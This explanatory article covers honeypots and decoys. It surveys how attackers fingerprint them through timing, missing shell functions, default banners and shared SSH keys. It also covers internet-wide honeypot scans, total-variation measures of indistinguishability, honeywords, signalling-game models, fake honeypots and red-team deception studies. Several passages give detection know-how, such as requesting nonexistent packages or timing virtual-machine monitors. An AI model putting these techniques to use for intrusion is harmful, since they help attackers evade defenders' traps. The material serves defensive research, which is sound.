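An intruder inside the machine can time operations there, which avoids network noise. A virtual machine runs most instructions at nearly normal speed, but the virtual machine monitor has to handle some of them, which slows them down. According to Durand and colleagues, an invalid instruction took more than three times as long on a VMware machine as on a physical one, because VMware and the host system had to determine where the error came from.

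This shows only that the machine is virtual, as many ordinary servers are. Durand and colleagues cite a 2008 study of 6,222 malware samples in which about 4% did fewer suspicious things on a virtual machine. The share was 39.9% when the machine had a debugger (a tool for examining a running program step by step). The figures are old, but the difference makes sense because few ordinary victims run a debugger.

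Owners can hide an extra layer by delaying the fast replies to match the slow ones. This slows the whole decoy, and it works only if the resulting speed is still normal for such a system. *A Review of Honeypots* describes HoneyPortal, which makes a simple front end and a real machine behind it look like one system. In its developers' tests, the timing was the same before and after a break-in, but the method added delay and made installation more complicated. For LLM honeypots, Bridges and colleagues still consider timing an unsolved problem.

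### Missing functions

Scripted decoys of industrial equipment have gaps like those in Cowrie's imitation shell. GasPot, which imitates the gauges on petrol station tanks, supported five commands. *A Review of Honeypots* reports that other researchers worked through the manufacturer's manual and built a honeypot that supported 113. Even so, they didn't claim that it was fully resistant to fingerprinting. Imitated equipment also needs a believable physical process behind it. Durand and colleagues note that a fuel level that falls perfectly predictably is suspicious, and that adding some noise can help.

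In an imitated shell, the first sign may be as small as a Tab key that doesn't complete a file name. Installing software is a better test. Ullrich (2026) explains in *More Honeypot Fingerprinting Scans* that Cowrie reports success for any package, so an attacker can ask for one that doesn't exist. Developers could have the decoy check a list of real packages first, but it would still have no working program to run after the installation appeared to succeed. An LLM imitating a shell has the same problem. Bridges and colleagues describe Beekeeper, a tool that uses an LLM to look for weaknesses in honeypots. Its developers found that downloading a file and then trying to use it often exposed the decoy.

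The usual fix for missing functions is to pass the intruder's commands to a real system, which brings back the work of restoring and containing that system. Containment restricts outbound traffic, which deliberately removes a function. *A Review of Honeypots* also mentions a honeypot whose relay to the real system had trouble with complex commands, so using a real machine doesn't guarantee a complete set of functions.

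A missing function can end a visit even if the intruder suspects nothing. Wang and colleagues found that attacks commonly stopped because the decoy didn't support a tool, the attacker had too few privileges, or the information the attacker wanted wasn't there.

### Combinations of weak signs

Several weak signs together can make an attacker suspect a decoy, even if none is decisive alone. Suppose one server in 1,000 is a decoy, and a certain sign is ten times as common on decoys as on real servers. Seeing it raises the odds of a decoy from 1 to 999 to 10 to 999, which is still only about a 1% probability. Three such signs raise the odds to 1,000 to 999, or about even.

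In general, the attacker multiplies the initial odds by a ratio for each sign:

new odds = old odds × L₁ × L₂ × L₃

Each L is the frequency of the sign among decoys divided by its frequency among real servers. Multiplying them is valid only if the signs are independent, and many are not. Little memory, few files and an address at a cloud provider often occur together on cheap rented servers. An attacker who counted these as three separate clues would mistake many real servers for decoys.

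Machine learning can take account of such connections. Bridges and colleagues describe work by Huang and colleagues, who trained programs on the services a machine offered, its network traffic and its response times. LLMs can now do some of this too, which matters for the AI attackers discussed later.

The owner doesn't have to remove every sign. In the example, removing one of the three cuts the probability of a decoy from about 50% to about 9%. Choosing which to remove is hard because the owner doesn't know what the attacker is measuring. The owner may spend a week making convincing files when the memory was the main clue.

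### Searching the whole internet

Three groups of researchers used these tells to look for honeypots across the internet. Scanning software made this practical by contacting billions of addresses automatically. Vetterl and Clayton tested whether about 3.3 billion addresses, 78% of the total under the older internet protocol IPv4, accepted connections. When a machine accepted one, they then sent it the message that best revealed honeypots for its protocol.

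| Search | Honeypots sought | Method | Number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetterl and Clayton (January 2018) | 9 | Unusual protocol messages | 7,605 |
| Morishita and colleagues (April and May 2018) | 14 | 20 signatures, mostly of default banners and web pages | 19,208 |
| Srinivasa and colleagues (published 2021) | 9 | Several checks in sequence, all of which had to agree | 21,855 |

Morishita and colleagues got most of their results without contacting the machines, because the search engine Censys had already collected the replies. They found more honeypots than Vetterl and Clayton mainly because they looked for kinds that Vetterl and Clayton didn't. For the programs and services that both searches covered, the totals were closer, at 8,321 for Morishita and colleagues and 7,604 for Vetterl and Clayton. Morishita and colleagues regarded their larger overall total as a sign that a simple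 method could work as well as a sophisticated one. Their method found fewer Cowrie honeypots offering SSH, 998 compared with 2,021, although some may have closed or moved between the searches.

Srinivasa and colleagues combined checks of banners, web pages, certificates, protocol behaviour and fixed replies. Requiring every relevant check to agree reduces the risk of calling a real system a honeypot, but it misses any honeypot whose owner has fixed one of these signs. The researchers also identified 33.9% of the honeypots using only information that search engines had collected, so an attacker could have avoided about a third of them without sending them any packets.

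The three totals don't show how many honeypots existed or whether their number was growing. A well-disguised honeypot, or one running a program that nobody searched for, appears in none of them.

### Defaults and late updates

Many of the honeypots were easy to find because their owners had left the default installation unchanged. Morishita and colleagues used signatures that described default installations, so the honeypots they found were almost by definition of this kind. They found few copies of Conpot, an industrial honeypot, and thought this was because its instructions explain how to customise it.

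The protocol tells that Vetterl and Clayton found were in the honeypot software itself, so even a careful owner's honeypot could have had them. Their scan also showed that many honeypots ran outdated software. Of 758 honeypots running Kippo, Cowrie's predecessor, 546 still had a tell that had been public for 44 months. Nearly half of the Cowrie honeypots lacked improvements made seven months earlier.

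Copying an installation can also give a honeypot away, because the copies share an SSH host key. Each SSH server should have its own key, which clients use to recognise it when they reconnect. In Vetterl and Clayton's first scan, 1,006 of 2,844 SSH honeypots shared 71 keys, probably because their owners had copied one installation, including its key, to many machines. An attacker who identifies one of these honeypots can find the others that share its key.

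Some owners have little incentive to make their decoys harder to detect. A researcher in Taiwan told Morishita and colleagues that government projects had encouraged organisations to set up honeypots, which may explain why there were so many in that region. A project that counts installations rewards owners just for setting up a honeypot. Owners also get little warning when a decoy is failing. Vetterl and Clayton's test messages left no meaningful entries in the logs of the honeypots they tested, so an attacker could identify the decoy and leave, and the owner would see only the usual bots.

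Updating a decoy takes less work than building a convincing past for it, but the update may come too late. Once attackers have listed an address as a honeypot, the owner may have to move the decoy to a new one. This particularly affects universities. Of the honeypots that Morishita and colleagues found on academic networks in August 2017, 80% were still running a year later, compared with about 20% on commercial networks.

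Neglected honeypots can also harm third parties. Morishita and colleagues found 21 FTP honeypots that attackers were apparently using to store malware and distribute it to other machines.

The 2026 literature suggests the habit has persisted. *A Review of Honeypots* quotes a finding that owners "seldom change default configuration options" and recommends the same remedies as the earlier studies, including new banners, separate keys and regular updates.

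### When hiding is worth the effort

In April 2026, Johannes Ullrich, dean of research at the security college SANS.edu, noticed someone testing one of his honeypots with absurd logins, including the user name "honeypot". The honeypot program Cowrie often accepts passwords more or less at random, so a successful absurd login tells the visitor that the machine is a decoy.

Ullrich could make the honeypot accept only a few fixed passwords, but that might keep out most of his visitors, as happened when Barron and Nikiforakis made their honeypots harder to enter.

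He wasn't sure hiding mattered enough to do anything about the scan. Many of his group's honeypots are on home connections whose addresses change, so an attacker's list of them soon goes out of date. The group is also mainly interested in scans of the whole internet, and doesn't expect to detect targeted attacks or attacks on previously unknown flaws.

This is reasonable for measuring indiscriminate attacks, where most visitors are bots that never check for honeypots. MTPot's developers gave Vetterl and Clayton a similar answer. They had built MTPot to collect copies of Mirai, a program that took over household devices, and Mirai didn't look for honeypots.

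The argument is weaker for honeypots with permanent addresses, because a list of those addresses stays useful to attackers. Some attackers keep such lists. Srinivasa and colleagues mention malware called Hide'n Seek, which carries a list of addresses to avoid, including some that belong to security organisations.

A decoy meant only to warn of an intruder on a company's network can also tolerate being recognised, provided it records every connection. If it records only login attempts, an attacker could identify it from an unfinished connection without setting off the alarm.

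Ullrich's reasons don't apply to research on skilled intruders or new methods, where the owner needs the intruder to stay. When Morishita and colleagues asked the technical head of a well-known security organisation why it ran default honeypots, he replied that "detection by attackers is not a big issue". They objected that he might think so because his honeypots still received plenty of traffic, from which he could learn nothing about the attackers who stayed away.

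An owner who can't remove the signs that give a honeypot away can at least watch for people checking for those signs. Lukas Rist, who works on the honeypots Glastopf and Conpot, suggested this to Morishita and colleagues. Ullrich's log, for example, recorded the address and method of someone looking for honeypots.

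## Measuring whether a decoy can be told from a real system

Fixing a banner or updating Cowrie removes a tell, but the owner still doesn't know how recognisable the decoy is. One way to find out is a blind test. An experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether to connect an observer to the decoy or to a real system of the kind it imitates. The observer sees the response and says which system sent it. Someone who guesses will be wrong half the time, so the decoy is indistinguishable from the real system if no observer can do better than that.

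### The lowest possible error

The best observer's error rate depends on how often decoys and real systems give each response. If a decoy gives response x with probability d(x) and a real system gives it with probability r(x), the total variation distance (TV) between them is

TV = ½ Σ |d(x) − r(x)|, summed over all responses x.

TV is the largest gap between how often decoys and real systems give a response from the same group, across all possible groups of responses. It is 0 if decoys and real systems give every response equally often, and 1 if they have no response in common.

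Suppose the observer makes a list A of suspicious responses and says "decoy" whenever he sees one of them. Let D(A) and R(A) be the shares of decoys and real systems that give a response on the list. He makes a mistake when a decoy's response is missing from the list or a real system's response is on it. At equal odds, his error rate is

½(1 − D(A)) + ½R(A) = ½(1 − (D(A) − R(A))).

He therefore makes D(A) − R(A) as large as possible by listing every response that is more common among decoys than among real systems. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the decoys' surplus on the listed responses equals their deficit on all the others. The surplus and the deficit are each half the total difference, and that half is TV. The lowest possible error for any rule based on the same response is therefore (1 − TV)/2.

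For example, if a sign appears on 60% of decoys and 40% of real systems, TV is 0.2. The best rule is to say "decoy" whenever the sign is present, and it is wrong 40% of the time.

TV is different from the textual similarity that Saengtong and colleagues measured. A login message with one misplaced space is almost identical to the real message, but if no real system ever prints that space, TV is 1 and the observer never makes a mistake. Two real machines also print different times and process numbers, which lowers their similarity without helping anyone identify a decoy. Bridges and colleagues accordingly treat fidelity and believability as separate criteria. They also report that in Weber and colleagues' study, a measure of similarity in meaning strongly predicted which replies the graders found convincing. Similarity may therefore be a reasonable substitute for asking people, but we can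 learn little from it about whether a program could detect the decoy by looking for the misplaced space.

### Adding up small differences

Most attackers can probe a system more than once, so a 40% error rate on a single probe overstates how well a decoy is hidden. Suppose an observer checks 25 independent signs, each present on 60% of decoys and 40% of real systems, and calls the system a decoy if he finds at least 13. He will be wrong about 15% of the time. With 101 signs and a threshold of 51, his error rate falls to about 2%.

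The error falls because the proportion of signs present varies less from machine to machine as the number of signs grows, while the gap between 60% and 40% stays the same. The variation shrinks with the square root of the number of probes, so if each difference is ten times smaller, the observer needs about a hundred times as many probes. If each sign appeared on 51% of decoys and 49% of real systems, the observer would need about 2,500 probes to reduce the error to 16%. Small improvements to a decoy therefore help more than they seem to, especially if the owner would notice thousands of odd requests.

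These figures depend on the signs being independent. If all 25 have a single cause, the observer is still wrong 40% of the time. In between, n probes with a correlation of ρ between each pair are worth roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, 101 probes are worth about nine, and no number of probes is worth more than ten. The error then never falls much below 25%.

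An intruder can also detect a decoy from correlations between its replies. Suppose half of all real servers run version A of a program and half run version B, and an LLM honeypot names one of them at random each time an intruder asks. He learns nothing from a single answer, because decoys and real servers give both answers equally often. If he asks twice, a real server gives the same answer both times, while the decoy contradicts itself half the time, so his error rate falls from 50% to 25%. After ten questions it is about 0.1%. A test that shows observers one reply at a time would miss this difference, so a fair test has to cover whole sessions.

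### Believability tests

Most tests of LLM honeypots with human judges don't produce an error rate. Weber and colleagues' graders found 52% of GPT-3.5's replies convincing, but how well they could tell these from a real machine's replies depends on how often they would have accepted the real ones. If they accepted 95% of those, the gap would be 43 percentage points, and they would misjudge 28.5% of an equal mix of real and GPT-3.5 replies. If they accepted only 60%, the gap would be 8 points and the error rate 46%.

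Other studies make the wrong comparison or test too few people. Bridges and colleagues describe a test of a honeypot called SYNAPSE, in which nearly 80% of 18 participants found the LLM version more realistic than a scripted one. This ranks two decoys but doesn't show how close either is to a real system. Johnson and colleagues came closer by having four security professionals attack both an LLM honeypot and a real Ubuntu server, without telling them that either might be a decoy. The professionals rated how realistic each one was, but they weren't asked to pick out the real server. Four people would also be too few for that test, because they would all be right one time in 16 by guessing.

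Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues (2009) defined a stricter test in *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents*, where they planted false documents to catch people who steal files from their employer. In their believability experiment, an attacker sees a decoy and a randomly chosen genuine document, and tries to pick the genuine one. A perfect decoy leaves him with a 50% chance, as in the coin-toss test. A success rate far below 50% is also bad for the decoy, because an attacker who picks the wrong document 80% of the time can reverse his answers and be right 80% of the time.

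The attacker in this experiment may use only the contents of the two documents. A real thief could also check whether the person named in a document exists, and Bowen and colleagues recognise that such attackers require stronger decoys. TV has the same limitation because it covers only the responses the observer can see. Someone with another source of information could probably tell the decoy from the real system more easily.

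Bowen and colleagues also ask whether an attacker who already has many known decoys can recognise the next one. They call a set of decoys perfectly variable if the attacker still can't do better than chance. A hundred decoys that all contain the same sentence would fail this test, even if each document looked genuine by itself. Attackers can recognise honeypots by their shared banners and host keys for the same reason.

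Legitimate users must be able to recognise the decoys every time, or the decoys will get in the way of their work. They therefore need a secret that the attacker doesn't have, and Bowen and colleagues left open how to keep it from an attacker with high privileges.

Their trial measured whether decoys catch people, which is easier to show than whether people believe them. If a document raises an alarm when opened, a tempting file name is enough to catch someone. They posted logins for their honeypots on web forums and received 20 visitors in the first week. Five set off an alarm, mostly by using credentials from the decoy documents. Some of the others may have been curious people who would never use a stolen login, so the trial doesn't show how many visitors saw through the decoys.

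### False passwords

Websites normally store passwords as hashes, scrambled values that a thief can't reverse directly but can match by hashing millions of guesses. In *Honeywords*, Juels and Rivest (2013) proposed storing the hashes of several false passwords next to each real one. These false passwords, called honeywords, are a kind of honeytoken. A separate server, the honeychecker, stores only the position of the real password in each list and raises an alarm if someone tries to log in with a honeyword.

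Suppose a thief has cracked all k passwords for one account and has to pick one or give up. Juels and Rivest call a method of generating honeywords ε-flat if the best possible thief, when he does pick, finds the real password with probability ε. Random picking succeeds with probability 1/k, so ε can't be lower than that, and a method that reaches 1/k is perfectly flat. With k = 20, which Juels and Rivest recommend, a perfectly flat method gives the thief a 5% chance of success and a 95% chance of setting off the alarm. With k = 2, it gives him a 50% chance of success, the same as Bowen and colleagues' perfect decoy.

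The simplest way to make honeywords is to change the last few characters of the real password. This works if the user chose those characters at random, but most people don't. For example, `57*flavors` is obviously the real password when the honeywords are `57*flavrbn` and `57*flavctz`.

Two other methods are perfectly flat. In the first, the user proposes a password and the system adds three random digits. The honeywords are the same password with other random digits, so nothing in the list shows which digits the user received. In the second, the system prepares a list of passwords and picks one at random to be the real one.

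Both methods succeed because the system creates the real password in the same way as the false ones. The owner of a honeypot rarely has this advantage, since he has to imitate software and hardware that other people designed. The drawback of honeywords made this way is that users must accept a password they did not fully choose. Erguler (2014), in *Some Remarks on Honeyword Based Password-Cracking Detection*, proposed avoiding this by using other users' real passwords as honeywords, and described the method as perfectly flat. That is true only if the thief knows nothing about the user. If a password contains the user's surname, for example, the thief can easily pick it out.

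Honeywords also limit the number of probes. The thief can test a password on that website only by logging in, and a wrong choice sets off the alarm. Even imperfect honeywords can therefore work well against someone who wants many accounts. If he picked the real password 75% of the time, he would still have a 94% chance of setting off an alarm within ten accounts. If the user has the same password on another site, the thief can avoid the alarm by testing passwords there, or by stealing that site's file and looking for a password that appears in both.

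### Why a whole machine is harder

An intruder can test a machine by running any program he likes and measuring the results, but a password is only a short string with no behaviour to test. Garfinkel, Adams and colleagues (2007) argued in *Compatibility is Not Transparency* that a determined intruder inside any virtual machine can tell it from a physical one. Virtual hardware can run ordinary programs well without behaving exactly like any physical machine.

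Some differences between a virtual machine and a real one are easy to see. VMware always imitated the same old chipset, so an intruder could find two modern AMD processors and eight gigabytes of memory on an Intel motherboard from the 1990s. The developers could imitate more kinds of hardware, but they would have to keep adding new devices as they came out, and every mistake would give intruders another way to detect the virtual machine.

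The virtual machine monitor's use of shared resources is harder to hide. A processor keeps a small table of recently used memory addresses, and the monitor takes up some of its entries. Garfinkel and colleagues wrote a program that measures the size of the table twice, the second time while running operations that trigger the monitor. If the table seems smaller the second time, a monitor is present. The monitor could simulate a full-sized table, but the intruder could then test the processor's other caches. To pass all such tests, the monitor would have to simulate every access to memory, which would make the machine extremely slow.

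The monitor can hide a delay by slowing the machine's clock. But the intruder can detect the delay without a clock by racing two operations against each other, one that the monitor has to handle and one that it doesn't. Simulating a whole computer with exact timing made it run about 25,000 times slower. Any connection to the outside world gives the intruder another clock, and the more time the monitor spends correcting the timing inside the machine, the further the machine falls behind that clock.

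The hardware has changed since 2007, but the main argument still seems right, because a monitor must use some of the resources of the machine it runs on. If it is, TV is close to 1 for an intruder who runs enough tests and compares the decoy with physical machines.

Garfinkel and colleagues expected ordinary companies to move to virtual machines, so they didn't think this should worry defenders. Suppose every decoy is virtual but only 1% of real servers are, and an observer is equally likely to face either. If he calls every virtual machine a decoy and every other machine real, he will be wrong 0.5% of the time. If 80% of real servers become virtual, the same rule will be wrong 40% of the time, even though the decoys haven't changed.

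### When an attack is worth the risk

An attacker doesn't usually face equal odds, and his two possible mistakes don't cost the same. If he leaves a real system alone, he loses an opportunity, but if he attacks a decoy he may reveal a method that took him months to develop. Let V be his gain from attacking a real target, C his loss from attacking a decoy, and q the probability that the machine in front of him is a decoy. Attacking pays on average if

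(1 − q)V > qC, or q < V/(V + C).

If V is 1 and C is 9, the attacker should attack a machine only when the probability that it is a decoy is below 10%. On a network where 20% of the machines are decoys, he stays away from all of them.

Suppose an attacker has a probe that flags 90% of decoys and wrongly flags 5% of real systems. If 200 of 1,000 machines are decoys, the probe flags 180 decoys and 40 real systems, and clears 20 decoys and 760 real systems. The probability that a cleared machine is a decoy is 20/780, or about 2.6%, so he attacks. For a flagged machine it is 180/220, or about 82%, so he leaves.

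By attacking only the 780 clean machines, the attacker gains 760 and loses 180, for a net gain of 580. Without the probe, he would have lost a net 1,000 by attacking all 1,000 machines. Compared with staying away, the probe is worth 0.58 per machine, so he should be willing to spend up to that much on it.

The owner can restore the deterrent either by adding more of the same decoys until they make up just over half of the network, or by keeping them at the original 20% and improving them until the probe detects fewer than about 58% of them. An owner who wants to keep attackers away therefore doesn't need perfect decoys, but a researcher who wants a skilled intruder to attack a particular decoy needs one that the probe doesn't detect.

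A bot that guesses passwords loses little by attacking a decoy. If C is 0.01, the threshold is about 99%, and the bot should attack nearly everything without probing first. Most visitors to honeypots behave like this, so the owner can't count on decoys to deter them.

### When the owner can respond

The calculation treats the network as fixed, but its owner can change how the machines look in response to what attackers do. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) models this as a signalling game. The owner knows whether a machine is real or a honeypot and sends the attacker a message by making it look busy or idle. The attacker then decides what to do. Real systems are normally busy and honeypots idle, but the owner can simulate users on a honeypot or hide the activity on a real system. The attacker also has a detector,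 with known error rates, that raises an alarm when the owner is pretending.

Pawlick and colleagues look for an equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. If real systems or honeypots are rare enough, the attacker ignores the detector and decides based on the proportions of each. When neither is that rare, the attacker uses the detector, and both players randomise some of their choices.

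The example with 20% decoys falls in the middle range. At first, the owner makes every honeypot look busy and leaves the real systems as they are, so the attacker gets the results already calculated. The attacker would then take machines that look idle for honeypots, so the owner can protect some real systems by making them look idle. The detector misses 10% of disguised machines and raises a false alarm on only 5% of undisguised ones, so a real system is more likely to mislead the attacker if it is disguised. As the owner disguises more real systems, the attacker has to start attacking some machines that look idle too.

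Solving the equations in the paper's appendix for this example gives an equilibrium in which about 96% of honeypots look busy and about 77% of real systems look idle. The attacker attacks about 90% of the real systems and 10% of the honeypots. Despite the owner's considerable effort, the attacker's gain falls by only about 5%, from 580 to about 552 per 1,000 machines.

No company would make three quarters of its working servers look idle for this purpose. The recommendation follows from the model's assumption that pretending places no burden on the owner. Pawlick and colleagues defend this assumption for programs that an owner writes once and uses many times. Their defense is plausible for simulated mouse clicks on a honeypot, but much less so for restrictions on what employees can do on a real server.

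The recommendation is also very sensitive to the detector's accuracy. If the detector caught 96% of pretences instead of 90%, with the same 5% false alarms, only about 2% of honeypots would look busy and 11% of real systems idle. Missed pretences would then be rarer than false alarms, so honesty would fool the attacker more often than pretence would. The outcome would change less than the strategy, with the attacker's error rate on each kind of machine falling from about 10% to 5%. But an owner who followed the model would have to know the attacker's detection rate to within a few percentage points.

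Pawlick and colleagues found that a honeypot owner can benefit when the attacker has a better detector. In their example, when 10% of systems are honeypots, an attacker with a poor detector ignores it and attacks everything, while one with a good detector heeds its alarms and leaves some real systems alone. When 40% are honeypots, the owner does best against the poorest detector. They conclude that defenders shouldn't always remove every tell, because a visible one can deter attackers. That advice makes sense only for an owner with real servers to protect.

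Pawlick and colleagues also assume that both players know the payoffs. They took the payoffs from earlier theoretical work, and an owner would have trouble measuring them. In the example with 20% decoys, an attacker without a probe stays away if the loss from attacking a decoy is more than four times the gain from attacking a real target, and attacks if it is less. The owner can't see which kind of attacker is coming and probably faces both kinds.

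Their assumption that attackers are rational seems to be a less serious problem. They tested it by letting the attacker depart from his best strategy, and in almost all cases the owner did better. The intruders who repeated the same blocked download on Alata and colleagues' honeypot were not calculating probabilities, but such people are easier to deceive than the attacker in the model. A bot that attacks everything may be acting rationally on different payoffs, so the difficulty of knowing an attacker's payoffs remains.

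A more doubtful assumption is that the detector's error rates are fixed. *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception* (2019), which restates the model, specifies that neither player can control them. In practice, owners lower the detection rate by fixing the flaws that give a decoy away, and attackers raise it by sending more probes. If each sign has a 60% detection rate and a 40% false alarm rate, an attacker who checks 25 independent signs has a detection rate of about 85% and a false alarm rate of about 15%. With 101 signs, he reaches 98% and 2%. He would stop when the time and risk of being noticed from another probe outweighed its likely benefit.

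## When real systems are taken for decoys, and decoys are counted as real

An attacker who mistakes a real system for a decoy leaves it alone. The system's owner benefits from this mistake and may want to encourage it. Researchers and search services make the opposite mistake and count decoys as exposed real systems, which inflates estimates of how many real systems are at risk.

### Fake honeypots

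In 2007, Neil Rowe and two colleagues proposed giving working computers some of the signs of a honeypot. *Defending Cyberspace with Fake Honeypots* compares this to a vaccination. The owner could leave the names of honeypot tools on the disk, put traces of the recorder Sebek in memory, slow down some commands, and move most ordinary files elsewhere so the machine looks little used. Rowe and his colleagues expected this to work best against skilled attackers, since they are the ones who notice these signs.

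Their model describes an attacker who becomes suspicious partway through an attack and can either finish it or start again on another machine. Let F be the time a whole attack takes, T the time he still needs, and p the probability that the machine is a honeypot. A captured honeypot is worth a fraction v of a normal machine to him, and d is a small penalty for what its owner learns about his methods. He should leave if

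T > F(1 − p(1 − v)) / (1 + dp)

In their example, F is 31 minutes, v is 0.2 and d is 0.03. An attacker who thinks there is a 50% chance of a honeypot should leave if he has more than 18.3 minutes to go. (They print 18.6, apparently because they left out d.) The signs therefore have to be visible in about the first 40% of the attack. Their conclusion was that making him 50% sure by 60% of the way through would be enough, but he would then have only 12.4 minutes left, and by their own formula he should carry on unless he is at least 74% sure.

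The model also assumes that any other computer would suit the attacker equally well. That is reasonable for someone building a botnet, but someone who wants a particular company's files can't get them elsewhere. Most bots never look for signs of a honeypot. Fake honeypots therefore mainly protect against skilled people who don't care whose computer they take over, and these may be a small share of attackers.

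Rowe and his colleagues tested parts of the idea. They showed pairs of texts, one genuine and one partly scrambled, to 14 students and staff and asked them which was genuine. The participants were right 64% of the time with technical documents and 54% with lists of directories, which is hardly better than guessing. People can evidently notice fairly subtle oddities, but the test doesn't show that an attacker who noticed them would leave.

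Researchers put two honeypots on the internet and gradually added signs that they were decoys. Attacks generally declined over 46 weeks. But the researchers had advertised the addresses at the start, new machines may attract more attacks anyway, and the study had no similar machine without the signs for comparison. The researchers called the results "not conclusive".

### Malware that avoids analysis

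Some malware behaves harmlessly when it detects signs of an analyst's tools, so that the analyst learns nothing. The owner of a working computer could exploit this by imitating those signs. Going by the 2008 study mentioned earlier, a fake debugger would have affected about ten times as many malware samples as a fake virtual machine, although malware that does fewer suspicious things can still do damage.

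The ransomware WannaCry, which spread around the world in May 2017, may be the largest case of real systems being taken for decoys. Each copy first tried to contact an unregistered web address, and stopped if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered the address, and most new infections then did nothing. He suspected that the check was meant to detect malware sandboxes, some of which answer every request to imitate the internet. If so, registering the address made ordinary computers look like sandboxes. Variants that used a different address appeared within days.

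### When attackers would ignore the signs

A sign of a honeypot loses its value as more real machines show it. Suppose 5% of the machines an attacker meets are decoys, and all of them show a certain sign. If a share s of the real machines shows it too, the probability that a machine with the sign is a decoy is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95s)

The chance that a machine showing the sign is a decoy is 84% if 1% of real machines also show it, 34% if 10% do, and just under 10% if half do. By the attack threshold in the previous section, an attacker who would lose as much from a decoy as he would gain from a real target should start ignoring the sign once about 5% of real machines show it. An attacker with more to lose should keep heeding the sign even when it is more common on real machines. If he would lose nine times what he would gain, he should heed it until about 47% of them show it.

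An attacker can also run a second test to check whether an apparent honeypot is fake. In Rowe and his colleagues' example, if 10% of machines are fake honeypots, the test is worthwhile only if it takes less than 26 seconds. They expected attackers to find testing worthwhile once the share of fake honeypots reached about 50%. Zou and Cunningham's test of outbound traffic would work, because a normal working computer delivers the attacker's traffic. It would take longer than 26 seconds, but an attacker who wanted to use the machine for months might accept the delay.

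If attackers do learn to ignore the signs of a honeypot, they will ignore them on real honeypots too. Rowe and his colleagues counted this as a benefit, though it helps the owner of the honeypot rather than the owner of the vaccinated computer.

### Warning professional attackers

An owner can also create suspicion by telling attackers that there are decoys. A summary from the computing association USENIX describes a pilot study in which experts attacking a network they knew contained decoys avoided its old Windows XP machines and concentrated on Windows 7. Both groups contained real machines and decoys, so the warning diverted attackers from some real and probably vulnerable computers without helping them identify the decoys.

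*The Tularosa Study* (2019) sets out the design of a larger experiment with more than 130 professional red teamers, whom organisations pay to attack their networks and find weaknesses. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses the results for 123 of them. Each spent a day attacking a copy of the same simulated network of 50 real machines. For about half of the participants, the researchers added 50 decoys, which answered scans much like real machines but resisted every attack. The researchers also told about half of each group, with and without decoys, that the network might contain deception.

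| | No decoys, no warning | Warning only | Decoys only | Decoys and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Average number of successful attacks reported | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Average number of detected EternalBlue attacks on real machines | 3.9 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Participants seen copying valuable files | 9 (26%) | 4 (14%) | 4 (13%) | 2 (7%) |

EternalBlue is a well-known attack on Windows file sharing that worked on several of the machines. Decoys significantly reduced the number of successes participants reported and the number of EternalBlue attacks they made on real machines. The difference in copied files was just short of statistical significance. When decoys were present, 52% of the commands that included a target's address were directed at a decoy. Every participant in the groups with decoys set off a decoy's alarm before reporting a successful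 attack on a real machine, so the decoys would also have worked as a warning system.

Participants who were warned about the deception reached their first decoy after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for those who weren't. They also set off more alarms in total, but only 11 of them tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 unwarned participants. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warning made people spend time hunting for the deception. They treat the extra alarms as wasted effort and the smaller number of participants attempting logins as a lack of progress. That smaller number could also mean that some participants had become better at avoiding decoys, although only one correctly identified any. That participant also mistook several real machines for decoys, and wrote that "every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot".

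The group that was warned but had no decoys is the best test of whether suspicion alone protects real systems, because any machine they suspected was real. One member complained that the network was full of deception, but the difference between this group and the unwarned one was not statistically significant. The fall from 8.4 to 4.8 reported successes may still be a real effect that groups of about 30 people were too small to confirm. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suggest that the simulated network had too few of the ordinary faults that a suspicious person might mistake for deception.

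Because the participants were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that decoys slowed them down. It is weaker evidence about criminals, who may have weeks to work and can abandon a network that seems dangerous. The participants had one day and risked nothing by attacking a decoy. The researchers also left out statistically insignificant comparisons for lack of space, so the published results probably look more consistent than the full set.

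### Missing the real weakness

A questionnaire takes far fewer resources than a simulated network. In *Honeyquest*, Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues (2024) showed 47 people, mostly security professionals, up to 174 short texts of the kind an attacker sees, such as file listings and replies from web servers. The participants marked the lines they would attack and the lines they thought were traps. They typically spent 19 seconds on each text.

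People who expect traps will suspect the odd things that genuine systems contain. In 9% of answers about texts with no planted trap or weakness, participants marked something as a trap. The lines they suspected most often included a joke about a "penguin-powered server" in a website's reply and `.sudo_as_admin_successful`, an empty file that the Ubuntu operating system creates by itself.

The researchers also tested whether decoys distract people from real weaknesses. They showed participants a text containing a weakness, such as an outdated version of the Apache web server, and the same text with a false line added. Across 216 pairs of answers, participants marked the weakness as something to attack 87 times (40%) without the false line and 68 times (31%) with it. The drop from 87 to 68 is the reduction of about 22% that Kahlhofer and colleagues report.

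The overall difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although the statistical test treated all the pairs as independent even though the same people had supplied several of them. Of the five kinds of false line, only the fake developer's access token and the fake address for a control interface had a significant effect individually.

This differs from the effect Rowe wanted, since the participants overlooked the weakness and didn't necessarily think it was a trap. They also knew that some texts contained traps, and they could mark as many lines as they liked without penalty. A real attacker who overlooks an outdated server can come back to it an hour later. The method is therefore useful for choosing which decoys to build, but the 22% doesn't measure how many attacks those decoys would prevent.

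### Decoys in the count of industrial systems

Industrial control systems are the computers that run equipment such as pumps, power stations and production lines. These systems shouldn't be reachable from the public internet, because their protocols often have little or no protection. In *All that Glitters is not Gold*, Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis (2025) used data from the search engine Censys to count the systems that were reachable. They included a machine only if it completed the opening exchange of at least one of 17 industrial protocols. Counting every machine with the usual ports open would have given about 23 times as many.

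They then looked for signs of honeypots and sorted the suspects by confidence:

- High confidence: the machine's replies match known honeypot software, for example by giving its default serial number.
- Medium confidence: the machine is at a hosting provider, has more than 30 open ports, or shows two weaker signs.
- Low confidence: the machine shows one weaker sign, such as having more than 10 open ports or being on a university network.

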